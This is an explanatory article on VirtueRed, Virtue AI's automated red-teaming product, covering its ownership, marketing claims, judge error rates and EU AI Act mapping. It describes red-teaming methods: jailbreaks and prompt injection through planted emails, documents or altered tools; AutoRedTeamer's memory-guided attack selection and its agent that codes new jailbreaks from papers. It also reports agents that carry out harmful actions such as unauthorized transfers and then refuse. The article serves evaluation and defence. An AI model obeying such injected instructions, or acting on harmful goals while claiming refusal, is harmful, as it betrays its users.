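# VirtueRed, Virtue AI's automated red-teaming platform

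## What is VirtueRed, and who owns it now?

VirtueRed is a commercial software platform that automatically attacks AI systems to find where they fail. Virtue AI, a San Francisco startup that four academics founded in 2024, built it for companies that run language models, chatbots and AI agents. A customer connects the system it wants to test, picks the kinds of harm to test for and starts a scan. Afterward, according to Virtue AI's *VirtueRed Usage Guide*, the customer can download a PDF summary report and an archive of all the failures. Most public information about VirtueRed comes from its sellers. Fortinet, a cybersecurity company that sells the FortiGate line of firewalls, bought Virtue AI in August 2026 and now owns the product.

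### Red teaming and the attack success rate

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find failures before others do. The practice comes from conventional security, where, as Techzine describes it, an independent group imitates a real adversary to expose blind spots in an organisation's defences. Attacking an AI system often requires no technical break-in, because ordinary text or an image can make it misbehave. The target is the model, application or agent under attack. A test case is one input sent to the target, together with a description of what counts as a failure.

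Two common attacks on AI systems are jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse, for instance by presenting a request for malicious code as fiction. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the system reads, such as an email or a web page, and the system follows them instead of its user's. Injection matters most for agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take actions as well as producing text, because a hidden instruction may lead an agent to send money, while a chatbot can only write something harmful. The industry analyst Kerravala (2026), in *Fortinet’s Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation*, compares an agent to a digital employee with access credentials.

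Some AI failures happen without an attacker. Axios' *Virtue AI scores $30M funding to keep AI secure* (2025) cites Air Canada, whose chatbot told a customer about a bereavement discount policy that did not exist. The airline became legally bound to offer the discount. Red-teaming products also test for such made-up information, usually called hallucination.

Something has to decide whether each response is a failure. That is the job of the judge, which may be a fixed rule or another AI model. The basic measure then follows:

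attack success rate = failures ÷ test cases

If a bank sends 200 test cases to its chatbot and the judge marks 30 responses as failures, the attack success rate is 30 ÷ 200, or 15%. Suppose 100 of those cases tried to extract personal data and produced 2 failures, while the other 100 asked for investment advice the bot should not give and produced 28. The separate rates are 2% and 28%, so the overall 15% doesn't reflect either one. The overall rate also depends on the mix of cases. With half as many advice cases and the same failure rate for each type, the same chatbot would have 16 failures out of 150, or about 11%. The judge's accuracy matters as well. If it passed 10 harmful answers in the original run and flagged nothing wrongly, the true rate was 20%.

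Firms automate red teaming mainly because people are slow and AI systems keep changing. Palo Alto Networks, which sells a competing product, cites scale, speed and consistency in *An Automated Approach to Red Teaming Language Models and AI Applications*. Kerravala argues more specifically that a conventional application mostly stays as it was on the day of the test, but an agent can behave differently tomorrow because the model's provider updated the model, a connected tool gained a function or a new data source brought in unexpected content. A single test before launch therefore becomes outdated. This is a good reason to test often, but it doesn't show that a given vendor's test cases are good or that its judge is accurate.

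### The products around it

VirtueRed is one of several Virtue AI products whose names and scope have changed. The company described three in its April 2025 funding announcement. VirtueRed used algorithms instead of human testers for red teaming. VirtueGuard was a set of guardrails, or filters that check inputs, outputs or actions while a system is in use. VirtueAgent interpreted company policies and regulations so that staff did not have to do it manually. Axios, reporting the same week, instead described VirtueAgent as a guardrail for autonomous agents, so its purpose may not have been settled yet.

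A year later, VirtueAgent was no longer on the list. An unofficial copy of Virtue AI's home page from April 2026, *One Security Solution for Your Entire AI Stack*, presents VirtueRed and VirtueGuard alongside two newer names, VirtueGov and AgentSuite. The company describes VirtueGov there only as "unified governance" for agents, models and apps. AgentSuite bundles testing and protection for agents, from the prompts they receive to the tools they call. Help Net Security's *Virtue AI AgentSuite enables enterprises to test and secure AI agents* called the testing half VirtueRed for Agents.

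By June 2026 Virtue AI had regrouped its products again on the same home page. AgentSuite-Red now tested agents in simulated workplaces, AgentSuite-Blue protected them in operation, and VirtueRed was a separate product for testing AI models as their owners retrained and updated them. VirtueGov no longer appeared among the main products. Whether a claim about "VirtueRed" includes agent testing therefore depends on when someone made it.

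### From startup to Fortinet

Virtue AI's four founders are Bo Li, Dawn Song, Sanmi Koyejo and Carlos Guestrin. *Virtue AI*, a page by its investor Lightspeed, lists Li as chief executive, Song as a board director, Koyejo as chief responsible AI officer and Guestrin as chief scientist. In April 2025 the company announced $30 million in seed and Series A funding, led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Walden Catalyst Ventures. It had 20 staff at the time, and Li told Axios it planned to reach about 50 within the year.

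In late June 2026, Meta hired much of Virtue AI's leadership. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* reported, citing an internal Meta post, that Li, Song and Koyejo were joining Meta Superintelligence Labs with other members of the team. Guestrin was not among those named. Neither side disclosed terms.

Meta hired Virtue AI's team but did not buy the company, which Fortinet later acquired. The best source on this is probably Cooley, the law firm that acted for Virtue AI. Cooley (2026) calls the Meta deal an "acqui-hire", meaning a deal made mainly to obtain a startup's staff, and lists it separately from the Fortinet acquisition. Axios also reported hires, and presented them as an example of taking on a team instead of a whole company. Some accounts described the deal as a takeover. The headline of Leiphone's *独家解读丨为什么是 Virtue AI*, a Chinese report of July 2026, uses the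 word for "acquire", although it refers to Meta acquiring the team.

Fortinet announced that purchase on 17 August 2026. Kerravala wrote the next day of an "intent" to acquire, but Fortinet stated in its announcement, "Fortinet Advances Continuous AI Protection with the Acquisition of Virtue AI", that it had already acquired the company. In the same text, reproduced in Pipeline's *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI for Continuous AI Protection*, Fortinet gave no price, stating only that the amount was immaterial to its business, and named none of the four founders.

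On 2 October 2026, Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, reported for Semafor that Meta was letting go of the employees it had hired from the startup. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, attributed the split to clashing work styles and said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". The split did not change who owns VirtueRed. The academics whose reputations sold the product had left for Meta before Fortinet bought it, and Fortinet has not announced that any of them came back.

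Fortinet has so far used the technology mostly for guardrails. IT Business Net's *Fortinet Expands AI Security with the FortiGuard Inline AI Security Service* (2026) carries Fortinet's 26 October announcement of a cloud service that inspects AI traffic passing through its firewalls. The service draws on FortiAIGate, Fortinet's gateway for AI traffic, which now includes Virtue AI technology. Fortinet (2026) reissued the announcement in South Africa in November, quoting an analyst, Will Townsend, who credited the integration with improving guardrails and performance. The announcement mentions neither VirtueRed nor red teaming. On 30 November Fortinet (2026) announced a hosted version of FortiAIGate, listing guardrails, usage policies and spending limits as its capabilities.

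The available sources don't show whether the product is still sold as VirtueRed. Virtue AI was using the name on its home page in June 2026, and the undated usage guide uses it throughout. Fortinet's August announcement describes automated red teaming across "more than 1,000 risk categories", the same figure Virtue AI had advertised for VirtueRed, but it does so under the heading "continuous AI validation" and never mentions the name. Fortinet may be selling the product as before, merging it into another product or phasing out the brand.

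### What the marketing promises, and who vouches for it

Virtue AI aimed VirtueRed at security, risk and compliance teams in large companies. Axios reported in 2025 that its customers included firms in finance, healthcare and IT, as well as several frontier labs, which build the most advanced models. Virtue AI's early marketing emphasized cost, claiming that automated testing would be broader and much cheaper than human testing. By 2026 the company was instead emphasizing continuous testing and documentation.

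Virtue AI promises continuous testing, arguing on its June 2026 home page that testing once a quarter, or even once a week, leaves gaps for attackers. In the usage guide, though, a person starts each scan by hand from the tests page. At least in that workflow, how often testing happens depends on how often the customer starts a scan.

On the same home page, Virtue AI offers "audit-ready evidence" for security and compliance reviews. The downloads partly support this, since an auditor who receives the individual failures can read them and disagree with the judge. In the April 2026 version, Virtue AI went further and promised an "authenticated third-party report". Techzine repeated the phrase, and Virtue AI described itself in similar words in a press release reprinted in SecuritySenses' *Virtue AI Closes AI Agent Security Gap*. Virtue AI does not explain on its home page who authenticates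 the report or against what standard. It was a third party in the sense that it was not the customer. But the customer pays for the scan and, according to the usage guide, chooses the test cases, so the scan is not what most people would understand by an independent audit.

Much of Virtue AI's remaining case for VirtueRed rests on its founders' academic standing. The company credits them with DecodingTrust, a study of how trustworthy the GPT language models were, and claims that the paper "defined AI risk assessment". It also advertises an average h-index of 108 for the founding team. (A researcher with an h-index of 108 has written 108 papers with at least 108 citations each.) In 2025 it pointed to recognition from the US National Security Agency, which by Virtue AI's own description was for research, not the product. These credentials are evidence that the founders know the field, which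 is a reason to prefer Virtue AI to an unknown vendor, but they don't show how well VirtueRed works.

The customer endorsements need similarly careful reading. Uber and Glean, which makes workplace search software, supplied quotations for the 2025 funding announcement, and the April 2026 home page adds several more. The table shows what each quotation is about.

| Organisation | Who speaks for it | What the quoted words cover |
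|---|---|---|
| Uber | Kai Wang, product manager | Working with Virtue AI on content-safety guardrails |
| Glean | Arvind Jain, chief executive | Collaboration on emerging threats and data protection |
| Procter & Gamble | Venu Vasudevan, senior director | The benefit of platforms that evaluate and guard language models |
| Microsoft Research | Zinan Lin, senior researcher | Praise for the red-teaming platform |
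| Together AI | Vipul Ved Prakash, chief executive | Securing models and agents in general |
| Emergence AI | Sharad Sundararajan, chief executive | Speed and accuracy of the guardrail models |

Uber and Glean have confirmed that they worked with Virtue AI, but not that they used VirtueRed. Axios pointed out that Glean and Virtue AI share an investor. Only Lin's quotation is clearly about red teaming, and in the part Virtue AI published, Lin does not say that Microsoft uses the product. Vasudevan discusses such platforms in general and does not call Procter & Gamble a customer.

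Another endorsement on that page is from Lip-Bu Tan, identified there as the chief executive of Intel. The same words appeared a year earlier in the funding announcement, which quoted Tan as founding managing partner of Walden Catalyst, a firm that had just co-led the investment. Tan was also a personal investor in Virtue AI. A reader of the home page would take the quotation as Intel's view.

The evidence is weakest for the best-known companies linked to Virtue AI. TechIntelPro's *Virtue AI Launches Agent ForgingGround for Enterprise Scale AI Red Teaming* describes Virtue AI as a trusted partner of OpenAI, NVIDIA, Anthropic, Zoom and Uber. Gold's reporting partly supports this for OpenAI and Anthropic, saying that Virtue AI had done work with both, and with the US standards institute NIST. Gold did not report that any of them had bought VirtueRed, and "work with" could cover anything from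 a paid scan to a joint research paper. The endorsements on the home page include no spokesperson from NVIDIA or Zoom, so the claim about those two rests on marketing alone.

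## How does a test run, and how good are the attacks?

Before a scan can start, VirtueRed needs a way to send prompts to the target and receive its answers. For a model on the customer's own machines, it uses a small program called the model server. The customer installs Virtue AI's Python package, starts the server, and gives it an address that VirtueRed can reach over the public internet. The customer then enters that address on the VirtueRed website and clicks "Connect". According to Virtue AI's usage guide, the customer next checks that the model appears in the list of applications, opens the tests page, chooses one or more targets, names the scan, picks the test cases and starts the scan. Afterward the customer can download a PDF summary, the failures and the full scan data.

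A local model also needs a short function named "chat", which receives the conversation so far and returns the model's reply. The customer lists which inputs and outputs the model can handle (text, images or video), and VirtueRed uses the list to determine which tests apply. For a cloud-hosted model, instead of writing a function, the customer selects OpenAI, Anthropic, Together AI or Google's Vertex AI and enters a model name and an access key. Any other server that accepts requests in OpenAI's format can be connected in much the same way.

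Virtue AI does not describe a login for the model server. Unless the package adds one automatically, anyone who finds the server's public address could query the model, so a customer testing an unreleased model would want to restrict access.

### What the scan can see

A scan covers only what the customer connects. A bank's chatbot is usually a language model plus standing instructions, a store of documents and some filters. If the bank gives VirtueRed an access key for the underlying model, the scan tests only that model, not what the bank built around it. To test the chatbot, an engineer has to route each message through the whole application. The message format in the guide has roles only for the user and the assistant, so for a local model the engineer must also add the standing instructions.

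Even then, VirtueRed receives only the reply. If the chatbot opens the wrong customer's file and doesn't mention it, the reply won't reveal the mistake. This limitation matters mainly for agents, which take actions as well as write text.

Technical errors can also distort the result. Virtue AI's sample code catches errors and returns the error message as if it were the model's answer. A judge would probably treat that message as harmless. If 100 of 1,000 test cases crashed this way and the target failed 90 of the other 900, the scan would report an attack success rate of 9%, compared with 10% among completed tests. Virtue AI does not say whether VirtueRed filters out these messages, but a customer can search for them in the full scan data.

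### AutoRedTeamer, the nearest published method

Virtue AI advertises more than 100 proprietary red-teaming algorithms, which outsiders can't inspect. The closest public account is *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, March 2025), which describes a research system. Four of its ten authors, including Bo Li and Sanmi Koyejo, listed Virtue AI as an affiliation. No available source shows that VirtueRed runs AutoRedTeamer, and the usage guide doesn't mention it. The paper is useful mainly for seeing how the company's researchers approached automated red-teaming.

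A run can start with only the name of a risk, such as "hate speech". A risk analyzer breaks the risk into parts, like coded language, and generates settings in which each might come up. A second module turns these into test cases. A third, the strategy designer, picks an attack from a library and uses it to rewrite the input.

The strategy designer chooses attacks using a memory of earlier test cases, the attacks used on them, and each attack's success rate and cost. When a new case arrives, the system looks up similar old ones and favors the attacks that worked, while still trying attacks it has used less. A judge scores the target's answer, and the score informs the next choice of attack. Another check replaces test cases that have drifted from the original risk.

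A separate agent expands the library. It searches an academic database for recent papers on jailbreaks, scores them for novelty and reported performance, and writes code for the promising ones. It also combines ideas from several papers into new attacks. Each attack is tested on a small set of harmful requests, and the agent revises any that succeed less than 30% of the time. Zhou and colleagues started with four human-devised attacks, and the agent added eight.

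The researchers tested AutoRedTeamer on 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark that measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests under attack (*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, 2026). The table compares AutoRedTeamer's attack success rate with that of the best of the other methods they tried.

| Target model | AutoRedTeamer | Best other method |
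|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.82 | 0.67 (AutoDAN-Turbo) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.28 | 0.14 (Pliny, a human-written prompt) |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.76 (AutoDAN-Turbo) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.96 | 0.96 (AutoDAN-Turbo) |

The paper's results show two wins, a tie and a loss, although the caption above them claims a higher success rate at lower cost "for all models". The abstract makes a narrower claim of a 20% improvement for Llama-3.1-70B only.

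AutoRedTeamer is more efficient than other methods on some measures but not others. On Llama, it used 14 model calls per test case, compared with 26 for an older method called PAIR, which matches the 46% saving claimed in the abstract. But it took nearly four and a half hours, while PAIR took an hour and a half. AutoDAN-Turbo used only 8 calls per test case, but it first used about 60,000 calls to develop its attacks, compared with 82 for AutoRedTeamer.

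Zhou and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. On GPT-4o, the success rate fell from 0.69 to 0.43 without the memory, and to 0.12 when the software picked attacks at random. The automatic search for new attacks contributed less. On Llama, the success rate was 0.82 with the full library and 0.75 with only the four human-devised attacks. The strongest of the three defenses they tried cut the success rate on Llama from 0.82 to 0.39. A customer who tests a bare model may therefore get a much higher failure rate than the same model would have behind its guardrails.

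Another experiment is closer to how VirtueRed presents itself because it started from risk categories instead of ready-made requests. Using the 314 category names in the AIR 2024 taxonomy, AutoRedTeamer achieved a success rate of 0.90 against a small Llama model, compared with 0.21 for a fixed set of human-curated prompts on the same categories. This is good evidence that adaptive attacks find failures that a static list misses, but weaker evidence about any particular category because, as Zhou and colleagues warn, the system may overfit to quirks of one model or test set-up.

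### What later work changes

These results are now mostly of historical interest because all four target models are at least two years old and the methods have since advanced. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) reports beating several earlier systems on HarmBench, but it counts a request as a success if any of 150 attempts works. Allowing more attempts raises the success rate, so its figure isn't comparable with AutoRedTeamer's 0.82. OpenAI had also built its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, by July 2026, according to *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), a notice from CSET, a Georgetown University research center.

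Later evidence on memory is mixed. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) reports one setting in which retrieving similar past cases did not improve an attack on agents, but written attack skills did. That experiment did not include AutoRedTeamer, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result, but the benefit may not carry over from chat models to agents. In the same paper, several older attacks often did worse than sending the harmful request unaltered, probably because the altered text looked odd enough to make the agent refuse.

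Virtue AI advertised more than 100 attack algorithms at the start of 2026, and by March it was advertising more than 1,000 for its agent-testing product. These figures may well include variants and combinations. AutoRedTeamer had 12. In *Guarding the Age of Agents*, an undated talk apparently from late 2025, Li, Virtue AI's chief executive, said that the company's research agent for red teaming had about 15, and that adding more "didn't dramatically improve" the attack success rate because the existing ones already covered most of the ground. That is a good reason to ignore the advertised totals and ask how the attacks perform on current models.

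### How often the judge is wrong

All of these success rates depend on a judge, which was GPT-4o in the HarmBench experiment. Even a fairly accurate judge can make a report misleading when real failures are rare.

Suppose a customer runs 1,000 test cases and the target truly fails 20 of them. The judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 3% of safe answers:

real failures flagged = 20 × 0.90 = 18

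safe answers flagged = 980 × 0.03 ≈ 29

total reported ≈ 47

The report shows an attack success rate of 4.7% when the true rate is 2%. Only 18 of the 47 reported failures are real, and two real ones are missing. Each reported failure is less likely to be real when the system is better defended. If the same judge scored a weaker target with 300 real failures, it would flag 270 of them and 21 safe answers, so 93% of the reported failures would be real.

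Repeated attempts make this worse. Software that tries up to ten attacks on a test case, stopping when the judge flags an answer, gives the judge up to ten chances to make a mistake. With a 3% error rate and independent errors, the judge would falsely flag about 26% of test cases (1 − 0.97¹⁰) for a target that never fails.

The example's 3% false-alarm rate may be too low. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts checked 270 of an automated judge's verdicts and found that it had missed 26 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 10 safe ones. The published error rates, 9.6% and 3.7%, are shares of all 270 answers. Based on the other published figures, only about 75 of the answers were safe, so the judge wrongly flagged around 13% of the safe answers. At that rate, the judge in the example would raise nearly 130 false alarms.

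The most pessimistic evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of four safety judges against 6,642 human labels. On a balanced sample of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Combining their verdicts didn't fix the problem because they tended to make the same mistakes. In one comparison, an attack that samples a large number of answers appeared to be the most successful, but it became the least successful after a correction for false flags.

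In that audit, people labeled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right, so accuracy over a whole scan should be better than a coin flip. But a sample of flagged answers closely resembles the list of failures that a VirtueRed customer downloads, so the result matters for interpreting that list. By the paper's counts, people agreed that 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers (22%) were harmful, although the percentages printed next to those counts are swapped.

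Virtue AI has not published an error rate for VirtueRed's judge in any available source. Measuring one would not be hard. *SIRAJ* (2025), which describes a red-teaming system for agents, compares its judge with human labels on 100 randomly chosen cases, and they agreed on 94. A customer with the full scan data can run a similar check by having someone read a random sample of the flagged answers and another of the answers that passed. The flagged sample shows how many reported failures are real, and the other gives a rough idea of how many the judge missed.

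### Testing agents in simulated workplaces

Judging an agent only by what it says is even riskier, because the harm comes from what it does. On 18 March 2026 Virtue AI announced Agent ForgingGround, a part of AgentSuite that puts a customer's agent into copies of business software such as Gmail, Salesforce, PayPal and Slack. The company uses copies because an attack on live systems could leak real data or move real money, according to the announcement, reported in Help Net Security's *Virtue AI brings continuous stress testing to enterprise AI agents* (2026). A simulation also lets testers reset everything and run the same attack again after a fix.

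Inside the simulation, an automated attacker plants material for the agent to find, such as an email, a chat message, a document or an altered tool. Virtue AI then checks the state of the environment to determine the outcome. In a payment test, for example, the agent fails if the simulated account shows an unauthorized transfer, whatever the agent wrote. This avoids much of the uncertainty of a language-model judge, provided someone has written the right check.

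The closest technical account is again a research paper, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It presents a system with more than 50 simulated environments, including many of the services in ForgingGround. The paper lists Virtue AI as the first affiliation, and Li, Song and Koyejo are co-authors. DTap strongly resembles ForgingGround, but no available source establishes that the commercial product uses the same code.

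One finding shows why checking the environment matters. Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's toolkits often carried out a harmful action and then refused the request. A judge reading only the final message could have counted that as a pass.

Reliable checks take a lot of labor, though. People designed a check by hand for each of the 3,876 attack tasks, and the whole project took about 16,000 hours of expert work over 20 months. A company whose agent uses in-house software would presumably need someone to build a copy of that software and write new checks for it. Virtue AI's announcement does not cover what that would involve.

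Chen and colleagues first gave the agents the malicious goals as plain instructions, and almost all of them refused. Optimized attacks succeeded more often. When a third party planted the attack and the user was innocent, the success rate ranged from 17.7% for OpenClaw (an open-source agent) with GPT-5.5 to 55.7% for Google's toolkit with Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Code had the second-lowest rate, at 25.2%. When the user was the attacker, Claude Code had the lowest rate, at 26.9% against 28.9% for OpenClaw with GPT-5.5. The text of the paper calls Claude Code the most robust agent under both kinds of attack, but the results support this only when the user was the attacker.

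The software around a model also affected the results. Planted attacks succeeded against GPT-5.2 46.7% of the time in OpenAI's toolkit and 35.6% of the time in OpenClaw. A company therefore can't rely on testing the model alone to predict how its agent will behave.

These percentages measure how well attacks that beat one agent carry over to others, not how often a real attacker would succeed. Chen and colleagues kept attacks that had beaten a stand-in agent, which ran GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's toolkit, and then selected the best by hand. This choice of stand-in may have put OpenAI's toolkit at a disadvantage. Outsiders can examine the full results and attack records, which the team links from its software page, *DecodingTrust Agent Platform (DTap)*. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), by another research team, uses the benchmark as a baseline and reports that its own test set is better at exposing weaknesses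 in current agents.

Techzine reported that Virtue AI had more than 30 simulated environments when AgentSuite launched in January 2026, and the ForgingGround announcement two months later cited more than 50. However, SC Media already credited AgentSuite with over 50 in an undated summary of another outlet's report. More environments help a customer only if they include the software its agents use.

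After a clean result from such a test, the agent may have resisted the attack, or it may never have opened the email that contained it. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to separate these cases, with 46 attack scenarios in 10 real open-source applications and independent checks on what happened. The benchmark tests the red-teaming services themselves, but VirtueRed is not among the four connected so far. For now, a customer with a clean report would have to check the agent's activity records to see whether the attacks reached it.

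## What are the risk categories, and what does mapping them to laws show?

A VirtueRed customer chooses what to test from a catalog of risk categories, which are named kinds of harm or failure such as "Malware" or "Pyramid schemes". Virtue AI also sorts many categories under articles of a law or headings of a policy, so a failed test can appear under a legal label. This practice is called framework mapping. The size of the catalog has long been a selling point. Verdict put it at more than 320 categories in 2025, and Techzine cited more than 1,000 in early 2026.

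### Counting the categories

The catalog in Virtue AI's usage guide is about half the size of the 2026 figure. It has eleven groups, and the number in a group's heading doesn't always match the number of items listed below it.

| Group | Stated | Listed |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 83 | 83 |
| AI Company Policies | 64 | 63 |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | 72 | 64 |
| Use-case-driven risks | 98 | 90 |
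| Healthcare and finance risks | 78 | 79 |
| Six groups for images and video | 168 | 168 |
| Total | 563 | 547 |

For the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, Virtue AI combines eight activities, such as disclosure, with eight kinds of data, such as health data, making 64 combinations. The count in the heading is 72, which would match nine kinds of data, so someone may have dropped one without updating the count. The use-case list is also eight short, for no obvious reason.

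Many entries repeat. A request for malware could fall under five of them, one each for the EU AI Act, company policies, societal harm, finance, and models that read images. Two lists, one of 30 names and one of 27, supply 141 of the image and video entries. Some of this repetition is reasonable, because a model that won't describe a violent scene may still draw one. It is harder to justify for company policies, where about 50 of the 63 entries also appear under the EU AI Act. Virtue AI doesn't explain whether each of these shared entries has two sets of test cases or one set reported twice.

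The guide may be out of date. It has no tests for agents, and according to CyberSecTools, a product directory, VirtueRed covers several frameworks that the guide omits, including the OWASP list of top risks for language models and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. The figure of 1,000 may therefore be right for a later version, but no available source lists that many.

### Where the categories come from

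Many of the labels closely match those in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, a taxonomy that Virtue AI researchers wrote with academics from Stanford, Virginia Tech and other universities. The team started with eight government policies from the EU, the US and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. They read every line by hand, recorded each risk they found, and merged entries for the same risk that were worded differently. They did not use language models for this work because they wanted to avoid invented content.

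For example, OpenAI's policy barred tailored legal, medical or financial advice without a professional's review, while the policy for Google's Gemma models barred unlicensed practice in similar fields. The team treated these as shared categories but gave accounting and government services their own because only Google's policy mentioned them. The team ended up with 314 specific categories, which it grouped into 45 broader ones, then 16, then 4.

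The team created 132 of the taxonomy's 314 categories (42%) by pairing items from one list with items from another. They paired every kind of privacy violation with every kind of sensitive data to get 72 categories, the same number as in Virtue AI's GDPR heading. They got the other 60 by pairing discriminatory activities with 20 protected characteristics, such as age and religion. In the usage guide, Virtue AI reduces those 60 to three entries, each marked "all protected characteristics", and lists all three in each of two groups. Writing them out in full in both groups would add 114 to the catalog's total without testing anything new, so the number of categories is a poor measure of coverage.

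Wider coverage isn't always desirable. Some of the categories come from Chinese rules against "subverting state power" and similar offenses, and AIR 2024 describes the enforcement of such rules as censorship.

### Turning categories into tests

In *AIR-BENCH 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a public benchmark of 5,694 prompts for testing models on the taxonomy's categories. Several of these researchers, including Bo Li and Dawn Song, worked at Virtue AI, but the usage guide doesn't mention the benchmark, and VirtueRed may use entirely different prompts.

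Language models drafted five to ten prompts for each category, and people then edited them. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt twice, once in an uncommon dialect and once with a claim that some authority endorsed the request. Each category therefore has about 18 prompts but only about six different requests. One changed verdict moves a category's score by more than five percentage points, so small differences between categories mean little.

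GPT-4o also acted as the judge, with separate instructions for each category. It gave 1 for a refusal, 0 for help with the risky request, and 0.5 for anything ambiguous. Its scores agreed well with those of human graders, with a kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). An earlier study reported 0.69 for a judge that used one set of instructions for all categories, though on different prompts.

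The researchers tested 22 models, all of them now obsolete. Claude 3 Sonnet refused 89% of requests, one of the highest rates, while DBRX Instruct, an open model from Databricks, refused 15%, the lowest. The most common weakness was advice in regulated fields such as medicine and law, where even Anthropic's models refused less than 20% of requests.

### From a failed test to a legal heading

Employment discrimination is one example of how the mapping works. Suppose a test case gives the model the résumé of a fictional 58-year-old applicant and asks it to argue for rejecting her because of her age. The model complies, so the judge records a failure. The closest VirtueRed category is "Discrimination in employment, benefits, or services", which Virtue AI places under "Article 5: Prohibited AI practices". A compliance officer would reasonably conclude that the model had done something the EU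 AI Act bans.

That conclusion is probably wrong. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, and employment discrimination in general is not one of them. The nearest are emotion recognition at work and using biometric data to infer certain protected characteristics. The Commission classes software that sorts job applications as high-risk, so companies may use it if they meet certain conditions. Rejecting the applicant for her age could still break the EU's separate equality laws, but the catalog has no heading for those.

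The test also shows only that the model will help someone who openly asks to discriminate, which is narrower than the test's name suggests. To find out whether the model discriminates unprompted, a tester could send it many pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's age and compare the ratings.

A perfect refusal rate can also mean that a tool doesn't do its job. One of Zeng and colleagues' examples is a prompt for a bank's AI assistant to decide on a $50,000 loan for a man with a credit score of 720 and an income of $75,000. Under the benchmark's scoring rules, a model that makes the decision fails. But a bank might buy a lending tool to make such decisions, and the Act allows this under its rules for high-risk systems.

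### Checking the other EU headings

Some of the 28 entries in the guide's Article 5 group, such as predictive policing, relate to one of the article's nine bans. Others, including guns, chemical weapons and worse job quality, don't match any of them. The guide lists social scoring, which the Act bans, under Article 6.2 with the high-risk uses. The newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The guide lists both harms under company policies.

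One possible cause is the difference between what the Act requires and what it only discusses. EU laws open with recitals, which explain the law's aims but are not binding. AIR 2024 found 23 of its 45 broader categories in EU rules when it included recitals, but only 7 when it limited the count to mandatory requirements in the Act. Zeng and colleagues, using the same taxonomy, counted 11 in the Act's banned and high-risk tiers, so even closely linked researchers can map the same law differently. Virtue AI's headings do not separate binding rules from the rest.

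Virtue AI uses "Article 52" for failures such as unlabeled AI content and impersonating humans, but the final Act puts the labeling duties in Article 50. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, that article now sets out how developers of very powerful general-purpose models must notify the Commission, normally within two weeks of reaching a computing threshold. Earlier drafts had the labeling duties in Article 52, so Virtue AI probably took the number from a draft.

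Article 15.4 seems to have the same origin, since the Commission's 2021 draft put cybersecurity in that paragraph and the final Act has it in Article 15(5). Virtue AI's twelve entries don't fit well under either number. ITPro's *Looking to use DeepSeek R1 in the EU?* quotes the final rule, which requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use or behavior. Most of the entries, such as malware and spear phishing, concern whether a model will help its user attack someone else, so a model could refuse all such requests and still be easy for outsiders to manipulate.

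Test results under two more headings can't measure compliance with the articles cited. Article 7 lets the Commission change the list of high-risk uses and requires nothing of companies, so a chatbot can't breach it by promoting a pyramid scheme. Article 10 covers the quality and handling of data used to build high-risk systems, but the guide's two entries under it concern whether a model generates or infers personal data. Promptfoo, a rival, focuses its EU tests on the banned practices and the high-risk list.

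### Whose policies are the "AI Company Policies"?

The eleven headings in this group follow President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, in the same sequence. They run from best practices for safety and security, through critical infrastructure, synthetic content and competition, to civil rights and consumer protection. The group's name is misleading because it suggests the rules that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish to forbid certain uses of their models.

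The clearest sign is "Supporting Workers", a category of four harms that include undue surveillance of workers and harmful disruption of the labor force. AIR 2024 traces all four to the executive order and finds them in none of the company policies it covers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so Virtue AI appears to be presenting material from a revoked order as company policy.

Company policies go out of date too. OpenAI removed its explicit ban on military and warfare uses in January 2024, and Zeng and colleagues found that newer versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer than 10% of requests related to either. A test based on the old policy would have counted answering these requests as a failure, even though the rule no longer existed.

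A customer may also have rules of its own, such as a bank forbidding its chatbot to quote a mortgage rate before a credit check. Techzine reports that VirtueRed tests a company's own policies, and Centific, a Virtue AI partner, has advertised "custom policy-based risk categories" as part of their joint offering. However, the usage guide doesn't describe a way to upload a policy or define a new category.

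Virtue AI has described custom rules in more detail for its guardrails. Help Net Security's *Virtue AI PolicyGuard turns AI policies into enforceable runtime guardrails* (2026) describes a product that takes rules from a PDF or a few lines of plain language and enforces them while a system is running. Users can also refine the rules over time, according to Computer Weekly's *Virtue AI PolicyGuard stacks custom AI guardrails with compliance frameworks*. The bank would still need to know how often an attack gets past the guardrail, which requires test cases about mortgage rates and a judge with instructions for that rule.

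### What the Act requires, and of whom

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed many of its rules for high-risk systems. The table takes its dates from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, and adds an assessment of what automated red teaming can contribute. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work.

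| Duty | Who has it | Applies from | What red teaming can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the nine banned practices | Providers and deployers | February 2025 for eight, December 2026 for the ninth | Whether the system will carry out a banned practice on request |
| Test the most powerful general-purpose models for weaknesses | Providers of those models | August 2025 | Direct evidence, since the duty is to run such tests |
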